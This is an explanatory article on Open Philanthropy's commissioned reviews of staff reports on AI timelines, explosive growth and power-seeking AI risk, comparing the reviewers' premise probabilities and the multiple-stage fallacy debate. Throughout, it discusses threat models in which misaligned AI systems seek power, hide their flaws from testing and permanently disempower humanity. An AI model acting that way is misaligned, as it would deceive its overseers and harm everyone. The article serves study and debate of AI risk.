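# Commissioned external reviews of AI risk and AI timelines reports

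## What is a commissioned review, and how were these ones run?

A commissioned review is a critique that a report's publisher asks a particular reader to write, and may publish with the report. At an academic journal, by contrast, an editor picks the referees, their comments usually stay private, and the editor can reject the paper. With a commissioned review, the organisation that wants the report published also picks its critics, and nobody outside can stop publication. However, readers may see the critique, often signed and with the author's answer beside it.

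Between 2020 and 2023, the American philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy gathered reviews of this kind for long reports by three of its staff, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith. The reports covered when artificial intelligence might transform the world, how fast the economy could grow as a result, and how likely AI systems were to take power from people.

### The funder and its assumptions

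Open Philanthropy started in late 2011 as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in 2017, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Open Philanthropy*, and is now called Coefficient Giving. The blogger Scott Alexander put its resources at $20 billion and thought this was probably most of the money in AI safety (Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*). Its staff's beliefs about AI therefore mattered a good deal to researchers who hoped for grants.

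A funder that divides money between AI and other causes needs some view of how soon powerful AI will come. Davidson explains at the start of the report on economic growth that a working estimate helps Open Philanthropy rank its causes. Open Philanthropy's staff called their long studies of such background assumptions "worldview investigations".

Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive at the time, gives the fullest explanation of why outsiders were asked to criticize the results in public (Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*). He and some colleagues had come to suspect that this could be the most important century in human history, largely because of AI, and wanted to look for fatal flaws in the idea before acting on it. They first tried talking to AI researchers and economists, but could not state the arguments crisply enough for anyone to refute them. So the staff wrote the arguments out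 as technical reports, and the funder commissioned outside experts to review them. Karnofsky also hoped that publication would draw out better rebuttals, on the principle that posting a wrong answer is the surest way to get a right one.

Karnofsky reported that the hypothesis survived and that he believed it more strongly than before. His judgement deserves some discounting, because he ran the organisation behind the reports and had suspected the conclusion from the start. He did concede a good part of the sceptic's case, agreeing that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He also pointed out that no academic field studies when transformative AI will arrive. Because there was no body of specialists to call on, Open Philanthropy matched each report to the nearest existing expertise: machine learning researchers for Cotra's, economists for Davidson's report on growth, and academics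 who work on probability and uncertainty for Davidson's other report.

The funder had already commissioned similar reviews of other people's work. In 2016, while weighing a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it had four of its own technical advisers and eight outsiders anonymously assess recent papers from the institute. Soares (2016) replied on the institute's behalf in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. Five years later, Soares was one of Carlsmith's reviewers.

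### Terms

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. The forecasts in these reports are credences, because nobody can rerun the century many times and count the outcomes. Davidson states in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* that the report's probabilities represent reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. Two careful people can therefore read the same evidence and give different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake.

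Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra's draft defines it as AI that makes gross world product, the total output of the world economy, grow by about 20–30% a year, some ten times the present rate. Davidson's first report instead forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson's second report concerns "explosive growth" of at least 30% a year. At that pace the world economy would double every two to three years, instead of every 20 to 30 as it does now (Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*).

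Carlsmith built the risk report around another concept, the APS system, which has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means the system beats the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research or military strategy. Agentic planning means it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives. Strategic awareness means its model of the world represents fairly accurately what it would gain by holding power over people. In the report, power-seeking means that such a system gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend.

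An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a permanent loss of control. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, filled in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form Open Philanthropy sent to Carlsmith's reviewers. He had no difficulty with cases where AI kills or imprisons everyone, but was unsure what else counted as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Would it count if digital copies of human minds ended up running the world, as in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*? Carlsmith answered that this depended on whether such copies are human in the relevant sense and on how deliberately people had handed power over. He added a case in which nobody persecutes humans but they lose the resources and opportunities to pursue their ends. A reviewer's probability of catastrophe depends in part on which of these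 outcomes the reviewer has in mind.

### The reports and their reviewers

Four reports have public reviews. In the table, Cotra's figures are the ones Alexander gives. Carlsmith's figure is the one Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer and severe critic of both reports, cites in the forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*.

| Report | Question | Headline number | Public reviewers |
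|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 (draft) | When will someone be able to afford the computation to train transformative AI, judging by quantities found in brains and evolution? | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 | Machine learning researchers; David Roodman, a colleague at Open Philanthropy |
| Davidson, March 2021 | How likely is AGI by a given year, judging mainly by how long and how hard people have tried to build it? | 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1–18%), 20% by 2100 | Joe Halpern, Robin Hanson, Alan Hájek, Jeremy Strasser |
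| Davidson, June 2021 | Could the world economy start growing by 30% a year before 2100? | About 30% | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ege Erdil, Paul Gaggl, Ben Garfinkel, Jakub Growiec, Ben Jones, Anton Korinek, Phillip Trammell, Dietrich Vollrath |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Will misaligned, power-seeking AI cause an existential catastrophe before 2070? | About 5% | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ben Levinstein, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, Nate Soares, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad, David Wallace, two anonymous |

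Davidson mentions three academic reviewers for the March 2021 report but thanks four people for reviewing all of it, so one of the four may have no separate public review. The 30% for explosive growth comes from an appendix to the full growth report, where Davidson says the answer might have been as low as 15% or as high as 60% on a different day. The shorter summary for general readers gives only "at least 10%".

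Cotra's 80% and Davidson's 20% for the same century differ mostly because of method. Davidson's first report deliberately excludes evidence about how AI works and how close AGI seems. It estimates what someone would expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how many researchers and how much computing power the field was using, and that AGI had not arrived. The result is a starting estimate, meant to be adjusted using other evidence.

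The reports also draw on each other. To estimate the chance of explosive growth, Davidson first estimated the chance that AI able to do any remote worker's job would exist by 2080. He gave Cotra's framework 70% of the weight and split the rest about evenly between expert surveys and his own earlier report. Cotra's best guess was about 70% by 2080, but Davidson used 50%, closer to the low end of Cotra's range, and reached about 45% overall. Carlsmith relied on expert opinion and both colleagues' reports for the claim that sufficiently capable AI might arrive within fifty years. An error in Cotra's model could therefore carry over into the other two reports, where an economist or philosopher reading about growth or power-seeking would be poorly placed to catch it.

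Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner each reviewed both the growth report and Carlsmith's report, and Garfinkel had also read drafts of Davidson's first report in depth.

Some related work was reviewed differently or not at all. Neuroscientists reviewed an earlier report by Carlsmith, which Cotra drew on, about the computing power needed to match the human brain. Karnofsky explains that the funder had not yet designed its process to end in published reviews, and it released records of more than 20 conversations with experts instead. When Karnofsky wrote, nobody had reviewed two other studies he relied on, one of past AI forecasts and one that extrapolates from the long-run history of economic growth, though much of the second reappears in the growth report.

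Davidson published a third report in early 2023, on "takeoff speeds", meaning how quickly AI would go from moderately to enormously capable. No commissioned reviews of it appear to be public. A reader, Trent Kannegieter, wrote a long critique with five arguments for later dates than Davidson's, and posted it at Davidson's encouragement. Because this was a volunteer's review, it falls outside the definition used here.

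### From questionnaire to publication

The procedure is best documented for Carlsmith's report. Open Philanthropy approached a few reviewers because they had well-developed views that disagreed with the report, in either direction, and it wanted their best objections. It picked others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. Some came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, inviting reviews from its members. Open Philanthropy did not prioritise finding out what machine learning researchers in particular thought.

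Each reviewer got the draft and a questionnaire, and could write to Carlsmith or call him while reading. Short answers were fine, and reviewers could also mark up their own copy of the draft. They sent the completed form to another member of staff, who by default passed it on to Carlsmith so that he could improve the next version. Reviewers could email that colleague separately with anything they didn't want Carlsmith to see. People may soften their comments when they know the author will read them, and the private channel reduced this problem for those who used it. Remarks sent that way would not appear in the published reviews, so readers cannot tell how many there were.

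Reviewers first answered general questions about whether the report's main project made sense, what its key argument was in their own words, and whether that argument was clear, reasonable and convincing. Garfinkel restated the argument in stages, from the automation of large areas of work through to permanent disempowerment, and Carlsmith confirmed that this was basically what he had meant. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that Garfinkel's later objections address the argument Carlsmith was making. The remaining questions covered the definition of an APS system and the particular steps of the case.

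Reviewers also had to give probabilities. The instructions acknowledged that the claims were imprecise and sought only "a loose sense" of each reviewer's view, but said that even rough probabilities were better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". Two people who both call a catastrophe plausible may have 3% and 40% in mind, and the estimates in this group were spread much more widely than that. A number can still hide a different kind of doubt. Garfinkel found it hard to put a probability on the central claim because he could not picture what the world would look like if it were true, or how the AI systems would be exercising power. The economist Ben Jones, in comments on the growth report, called 30% growth very unlikely but chose not to give a figure (Jones, in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*).

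Carlsmith then replied within each review, in blue text directly below the relevant passage. Garfinkel, for example, thought the three-part definition of an APS system inelegant and proposed a shorter one: a system that can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith liked the framing but rejected the definition because it would include systems that can make plans without pursuing any objective of their own, which he wanted to exclude. He had also meant to measure capability against today's world, to allow for a future in which everyone has better defences and a capable system gains little. He largely agreed with another point, that a network of many AI components might behave quite unlike one large model, but said he was not sure how much it mattered.

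The review of Davidson's first report worked somewhat differently. Reviewers answered general questions, including whether a different range of probabilities would have seemed more appropriate and whether any major issue needed fixing before publication. They then commented on a list of the report's main claims, and Davidson replied in a short essay at the end. The draft they reviewed gave about a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, and the published report gives 8%. For the growth report, Jones wrote a free-standing essay, and Davidson answered at length.

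Publication depended on the reviewers' consent. Carlsmith (2021) posted the first batch in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on 16 December 2021, with a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. Two reviewers are unnamed and described as a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to have it published in that format. Lifland's review joined the collection in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023. For the growth report, Open Philanthropy likewise linked only to reviews whose writers gave permission. The public reviews may therefore be more favorable or more critical than the full set, and outsiders cannot check which.

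Five of the nine public reviewers of the growth report (Jones, Vollrath, Gaggl, Aschenbrenner and Erdil) read the final version. The other four, including Korinek and Growiec, read drafts, and Davidson warns that the text changed significantly after some of the reviews. A complaint from one of these four may therefore concern a passage that is no longer in the report.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had earlier worked at a university centre that Open Philanthropy funded, recalled in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that worldview investigations generally took more than a year, and that expert review was a slow "last mile" before publication. Shah was outside the team and writing from memory, but the few available dates fit his account. Hanson's review of Davidson's first report is dated 9 December 2020 (Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative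 priors over AI timelines"*), and Davidson published the report three and a half months later, on 25 March 2021. Roodman wrote his review of Cotra's draft in April 2020, and it was added to the public folder some time after the others.

It is unclear whether the reviewers were paid. The instructions to Carlsmith's reviewers contain nothing about a fee, and Karnofsky writes that Open Philanthropy "commissioned" the reviews without saying what, if anything, it paid. Several academics spent long enough on their answers that a fee would be unsurprising, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published one. It did acknowledge paying for a later exercise, in 2023, in which the forecasting company Good Judgment collected reviews of Carlsmith's report from 21 people with top records in forecasting tournaments.

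## How far apart were the reviewers' estimates of risk from power-seeking AI?

The twelve people whose reviews of Carlsmith's report are public gave estimates of the risk of catastrophe ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a nearly four-million-fold difference. Almost all of them worked through the same premises as Carlsmith, so readers can see at which steps they disagreed with him and with one another.

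### The six premises

Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises that would all have to hold for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises holding. The short names below come from the reviewers' form.

1. Timelines, 65%. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
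2. Incentives, 80%. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty, 40%. It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. High-impact failures, 65%. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage between them in 2021 dollars.
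5. Disempowerment, 40%. This power-seeking, added together, grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe, 95%. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The power-seeking has to come from a problem with the systems' own objectives, so a case in which a dictator orders an AI to seize a country does not count.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that involve power-seeking but don't fit every premise.

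He defends each number briefly. The 65% for timelines is his own forecast, and he invites readers who disagree to substitute another. The 80% for incentives is the chance of strong incentives to build systems with all three APS properties, not just the chance that somebody will want to build AI agents. The remaining 20% mostly covers a future in which collections of specialised systems do the work without adding up to an APS system.

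The 40% for alignment difficulty compares how hard it is to build a fully safe system with how hard it is to build a dangerous one that looks good enough to deploy. Carlsmith expects the safe system to be very hard to build, but he thinks ordinary testing would expose many of the dangerous system's problems unless it managed to hide them. If the first three premises hold, he thinks somebody will probably deploy a system they shouldn't, although earlier accidents may have made people more cautious. He gives disempowerment only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human power. He admits that he hasn't thought very much about the 95%.

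In the discussion under the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith said that optimistic and pessimistic settings for the premises gave risk estimates from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but left the six original numbers in the report.

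### Twelve sets of numbers

The table below gives the probabilities that Carlsmith published with the reviews, ordered from the lowest overall estimate to the highest.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% (ambiguous) | 50% | none | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (possibly misread) | <0.001% |
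| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
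| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | not separate | 95%, given timelines only | 95% for the last three together | | | >77% |

Seven reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's 5%, and five gave estimates above it. The median is 2.75%, but the mean is about 17% because Kokotajlo's and Soares's estimates make up 70% of the total. Without those two, the mean is about 6%. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so gives more weight to very small numbers, is about 1%. None of these averages is a good measure of expert opinion in general, since the funder picked some of the reviewers because they disagreed with the report. The spread is more informative. Four of the twelve estimates fall outside the range of 0.1% to 40% that Carlsmith got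 by varying his own assumptions, two below it and two above.

Some of the entries are doubtful. Carlsmith noted that Anonymous 2, the academic computer scientist, gave no figure for alignment difficulty and may have meant 0.99% rather than 99% for timelines. He also suspected that this reviewer had misread the catastrophe premise, which is that disempowerment would be a catastrophe if it happened. Almost everyone else gave that premise 50% or more. If Anonymous 2 had meant 95%, that reviewer's other answers would allow an overall figure of up to about 0.5%, several hundred times the published ceiling. Wallace skipped the catastrophe premise, and his 2% is the rounded product of his answers to the other five.

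Soares based his estimate on a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, with one premise on timelines, one on alignment difficulty and one covering everything after that. This makes his estimate harder to compare with the others step by step, although he later gave rough figures for all six premises of the full argument. Lifland's 30% applies only to catastrophes that satisfy all six premises, but he would have said 35–40% for any existential catastrophe brought about by AI.

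### How Thorstad and Carlsmith ended up 230,000 times apart

Thorstad's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 1 in 4.5 million, some 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate. Dividing Carlsmith's probability by Thorstad's for each premise gives six ratios that multiply to the whole gap, so the logarithm of each ratio measures that premise's share of it.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Ratio | Share of the gap (log scale) |
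|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 0.87 | −1% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 4 | 11% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 48% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 6% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 80 | 35% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 0.97 | 0% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment make up about 84% of the gap. Thorstad doubted that building safe systems would be much harder than building dangerous ones that look safe. But he was more confident than Carlsmith that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and he thought it slightly more likely that disempowerment, if it happened, would be a catastrophe.

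Doubt about the case for concern has persisted. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this case needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis (roughly, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find power useful), and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version.

### Where the other reviewers disagreed

Thorstad's estimate is so far from the others that including it would largely determine any measure of the spread. Anonymous 2's answers are uncertain, and Soares didn't use the six premises. For the other nine reviewers, multiplying each person's answers together still gives estimates from 0.4% to 44%, with the highest more than 100 times the lowest.

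These nine reviewers' estimates ranged from 10% to 95% for high-impact failures, 10% to 90% for timelines, 20% to 95% for disempowerment, and 15% to 80% for alignment difficulty. Their estimates were closer for incentives (50% to 90%) and catastrophe (50% to 98%).

A wide range on one premise doesn't necessarily lead to a wide range in the final estimates, since a reviewer who is low on one premise may be high on the next. Splitting the variance of the logarithms of the estimates among the premises shows how much each contributes to the overall spread. Timelines account for about 27%, alignment difficulty for 26%, disempowerment for 23%, high-impact failures for 14%, catastrophe for 10% and incentives for 1%, so no single premise explains most of the disagreement. Reviewers with low overall estimates tended to expect APS systems later, to think them easier to make safe, and to think that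 people would stop them before the damage became total.

The reviewers with low overall estimates also doubted different premises. The panel's median for each premise was at least as high as Carlsmith's figure, except on catastrophe. It was about 58% for alignment difficulty and 50% for disempowerment, compared with Carlsmith's 40% for both. Multiplying the six medians gives 8–9%, well above Carlsmith's overall estimate, but the median of the reviewers' overall estimates is only 2.75%. This is because one low probability makes the whole product low, and most of the reviewers with low overall estimates gave at least one. Wallace gave 10% to timelines, Anonymous 1 gave 10% to high-impact failures, and Garfinkel gave 15% to alignment difficulty.

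In at least some cases, reviewers seem to have expressed the same doubt through different premises. Anonymous 1 gave a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and a 90% chance that it would lead to disempowerment. Aschenbrenner gave a 65% chance of such a failure and a 20% chance that total disempowerment would follow. Although they disagreed sharply about both premises, their estimates imply similar chances, 9% and 13%, that misaligned systems would lead to disempowerment. Garfinkel wrote on Open Philanthropy's form that he found the two premises hard to judge separately. He didn't know whether to picture a trillion dollars of damage as a financial crash, a pandemic, wrecked infrastructure or a policy that slowed growth, and he would rather have estimated disempowerment directly.

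### The multiple-stage objection

Several reviewers thought that multiplying probabilities had pushed the estimates down. The alleged error, called the multiple-stage fallacy, is to split a claim into many steps, give each a moderate probability, and multiply them to get a number that is far too low.

Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* gives the fullest version of this objection. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to assign each step a probability not too far from 50%, so an estimate with *n* steps comes out at around 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is between those two figures and close to their geometric mean, so Soares worried that it mostly reflected the report's format.

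In principle the number of steps should not change the result, because the probability that A and B both happen is exactly the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and the same holds for any number of steps. The error comes from setting the later, conditional probabilities too low. Soares argued that if the first one or two surprising premises came true, some underlying cause would probably make the rest likely too, so the later probabilities should climb towards certainty.

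A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world, one where each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening and one where each has a 10% chance. Someone who knows nothing else should give any single step a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the chance that all six happen is about 27%, because each step that happens makes the first kind of world more likely. After two steps have happened, the third has an 89% chance.

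Soares's real example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, which Carlsmith, in his reply, connects with Donald Trump's run for the Republican nomination. If Trump was simply a very effective campaigner, getting through the early stages was a sign that he would get through the later ones.

Carlsmith's report itself lists three ways that splitting the argument into premises could bias the estimate. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. They may also avoid very high probabilities, so that each extra premise lowers the total. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false, which is why Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound. He re-ran the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as an argument for survival and got about 95%.

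Soares gave him some credit for the shorter version and none for the positive one. In the positive version, humanity survives if any one of the premises fails. Moderate guesses then push the chance of survival up towards 63 in 64, so a 95% chance of survival reflects the same bias as a 5% risk of catastrophe. Soares wanted an account in which survival needs several things to go right. As an illustration, he suggested that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

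Lifland made a similar complaint, using an analogy to board games. Good players think about the positions from which they are likely to win, but Carlsmith's premises describe only how a particular disaster might come about. Lifland thought this made it easy to picture one dangerous system and forget how many actors would all have to refrain from deploying one. If safety depends on all of them, a very high probability of failure may be right, but people are reluctant to write down numbers that look overconfident.

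Carlsmith replied that arguments differ in how many separate things they require to be true, which he called their "true conjunctiveness". For example, being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery, is no likelier just because estimating its probability involves multiplying many factors. An argument should be divided where the real uncertainties are, with any common cause made a separate premise. He thought that AI arriving by 2070, alignment being a real problem, and people failing to deal with it were separate claims that any version of the argument needed. He saw some possible common causes, such as a very fast rise in capabilities or general incompetence in the world's response, but the difficulty of alignment does not seem to depend much on when AI arrives.

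He also objected to the alternatives, arguing that Soares's list of requirements for survival works only if humanity needs everything on it, and that people might survive with less time or a weaker research culture. He said that starting from a good future, as Lifland suggested, would bring in human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that this would make the project harder but still wanted to know which states of the world would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

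Readers on the forum had disagreed about the estimate. One said that 5% implied an awful lot of confidence that nothing would go wrong. Another, who had forecasting experience, defended the method, saying that working through the steps corrects for people's tendency to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, though the longest chain that forecaster had used was four steps. After the reviews came out, someone else pointed out that adding ten harmless-looking premises at 99% each would reduce an estimate to about 90% of its value.

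Both sides seem partly right. Soares did not show that Carlsmith's premises were the wrong ones, and a long argument isn't a mistake if its steps are real. But Carlsmith conceded one case of the problem Soares described. He said he was thinking of raising his probability of disempowerment, because a trillion dollars of damage and total disempowerment might be more closely linked than he had allowed.

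### How much of the spread comes from the format?

A few reviewers gave enough information to compare their product with another of their own estimates. The comparison gives a rough idea of the size of the effect.

Soares ran the test on himself and got 77% with three premises and about 69% with six, which he quickly filled in as 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. He thought even 77% was too low. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, but his stated overall estimate was 65%. He explained under the published reviews that his real view was more pessimistic than the product because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel, at the low end, was surprised at how small his 0.4% estimate was. He would have guessed closer to a couple of percent, and he was open to the idea that the long chain of premises had biased him downwards, even if the argument really does have many parts. Carlsmith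 replied that he was open to it too and was thinking about how to deal with it.

The format may have lowered Soares's number by about a tenth, Kokotajlo's by a third and Garfinkel's by a factor of about five. These effects are small compared with the disagreement between the reviewers. Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's products differ by a factor of more than 100. If 2% for Garfinkel and 65% for Kokotajlo are used instead, the estimates still differ by a factor of about 32, which is roughly three quarters of the original gap on a logarithmic scale.

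The critics of the format also got high numbers when they used it. Lifland's product was 30%, Kokotajlo's 44% and Soares's 69%, between six and thirteen times Carlsmith's. Before any of these reviews were public, Carlsmith predicted under his forum post that people who disagreed strongly with his conclusion would disagree about the premises, which was mostly true of these three.

The reviewers' own explanations also fit the numbers. Aschenbrenner told Open Philanthropy that he mainly disagreed about correction, meaning people's ability to contain systems that misbehave, and about catastrophe. His answers on disempowerment and catastrophe are each about half of Carlsmith's. His lower figure for timelines, 25%, makes a bigger difference than either, although he didn't list it among his main disagreements. Garfinkel named alignment difficulty as the most important difference, and it is the premise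 with the largest ratio between his answer and Carlsmith's.

The problem of conditional probabilities looks most serious in Thorstad's estimate. He gave the premise about alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1%. If that premise turned out to be true, and misaligned systems then did a trillion dollars of damage, he would have been badly wrong about how these systems behave, and it is hard to see why he should still give disempowerment only 0.5%. He might have separate reasons, since he was sceptical that humanity could lose power permanently at all. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, his overall estimate would have been eighty times higher, at about 0.002%, but still nearly 3,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Much of the four-million-fold range therefore depends on one or two extreme answers, though the reviewers would still disagree about whether the risk is negligible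 after almost any correction to them.

The format could also have made the reviewers' views look more alike than they were. They had all read Carlsmith's numbers in the report, and the form listed his six probabilities and the 5% again before asking for an overall figure. Nine of the reviewers' answers on individual premises are identical to his. Aschenbrenner gave the same probability as Carlsmith for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, and four reviewers gave exactly 80% for incentives. Some of them may have agreed with him, but one reader who tried the exercise after publication reported having "hopelessly anchored" on almost everything in the report, while still arriving at about 50%.

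Most reviewers never estimated the overall risk directly, so the reviews don't show how far such estimates would have differed from the products of the premise probabilities. Ten reviewers gave probabilities for at least five premises that can be multiplied without guesswork. For all of them except Kokotajlo, the stated overall figure is the product, allowing for rounding. Garfinkel wrote only that his answers implied 0.4%. When Good Judgment surveyed its forecasters in 2023, it added a question at the end of the form asking whether their product differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction.

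## What did those reviewers object to, and how did Carlsmith reply?

Some reviewers thought Carlsmith was too worried about AI risk, while others thought he was not nearly worried enough. He sometimes replied to one side with an example that the other had used against him. He and Kokotajlo continued arguing in the comments under the published reviews.

### When APS systems might arrive

Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel all thought it unlikely that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070. Aschenbrenner wrote on Open Philanthropy's form that he saw strategic awareness as the hard part. Planning over long periods, with an accurate picture of what power would bring, seemed to him much harder than matching people at language, so he expected APS systems well after other very capable AI. This delay mattered because people would by then have years of experience and strong AI tools to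 help with safety. His overall estimate was 0.5%, and it would have been about 1.3% with Carlsmith's timeline and his other answers unchanged. Carlsmith agreed that the planning would have to be sophisticated, but said he was already forecasting something beyond a human-level language model.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argued that advanced AI would arrive earlier than Carlsmith expected. He thought AI had plausibly come further since 1970 than it still had to go. Sceptics used to name specific things computers couldn't do, such as recognising images or playing Go, but he found that by 2021 they struggled to name any. Carlsmith compared AI's progress with that of copying a human brain in software, where more than fifty years of good neuroscience may have covered less than half the distance. He also doubted that a shortage of named obstacles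 meant much. Engineers can list the obstacles to fast interstellar spacecraft because they understand the physics, and he didn't think anyone understood AI that well. Soares summed up his position as "wanna bet?", and Carlsmith was open to betting but wanted to work out his own view first.

The exchange with Kokotajlo was more technical. Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, and part of his case came from his essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of compute*. The essay is about what people could build with the methods of about 2020 and a trillion times more computation, or 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who sees, say, an 80% chance that this would be enough should see at least a 40% chance that six orders of magnitude would be enough. He expected AI developers to cover five or six of them within a decade.

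Carlsmith objected that the essay seemed to work by making a trillion sound like a lot, and he asked why the same reasoning would not have predicted imminent AI in earlier periods. He also thought the step from 80% to 40% required spreading the probability evenly over all twelve orders of magnitude.

Under Carlsmith's post, Kokotajlo replied that before about 2010 there were no scaling trends to extrapolate, and that training computation was growing by only one or two orders of magnitude a decade. He also drew graphs to show that anyone who gives 80% probability to twelve orders of magnitude being enough, and very little to six, must concentrate probability near twelve and then drop it steeply. He thought nobody could tell such outlandish hypothetical systems apart well enough to justify that shape.

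Carlsmith accepted something close to this for someone who puts 80% on twelve orders of magnitude, and said he would edit his reply. But his own figure was 65%, which left only 25% for the first six. He therefore put about 20% on arrival by 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. Kokotajlo thought the difference mattered little for decisions. Carlsmith thought it might well matter, particularly if early arrival makes the risk much higher.

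By the end they agreed that the trends in models like GPT-3 would probably continue for at least a few more orders of magnitude, but they still disagreed about whether better text prediction would lead to APS systems. Carlsmith had suggested looking for limits in mathematics and logical reasoning, citing DeepMind's paper on its language model Gopher, though he added that other recent results were also relevant.

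### What counts as planning, and what counts as an objective

Garfinkel and Carlsmith spent much of their exchange finding out that they used the word "planning" differently. On Open Philanthropy's form, Garfinkel explained that a system has a policy, its overall rule for turning inputs into actions, and can improve that policy either by trying things in the real world or by running a simulation. Planning is improving the policy by simulation, when the simulation is somehow internal to the system. On this view, a neural network with fixed weights, which passes its input once through its layers and gives an answer, can't plan at all.

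Carlsmith cared instead about whether a system chooses its actions by modelling their effects in order to achieve objectives. In principle, a network with fixed weights could do that within a single forward pass.

The two tried to settle this in the comments using the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The full version uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out possible continuations before each move. Garfinkel pointed out that without the search, the network just gives the move its training has already fixed, and more time doesn't improve it. He granted that a very deep network might do something like planning in one pass, but thought eight layers were far too few. Another commenter noted that extra training can replace much of the search at a favourable rate.

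Carlsmith then proposed a test in which the system is given a problem, runs its simulations, and is given the same problem again. If the earlier simulations can improve the second answer, the system plans in Garfinkel's sense. He called this "Ben-planning" and his own looser notion "Joe-planning", and agreed that Ben-planning brings an extra danger, because the system can change its behaviour without any new data. But he thought the case for concern needed only Joe-planning, because a new model might run better simulations than its predecessors and notice for the first time that taking power would help it.

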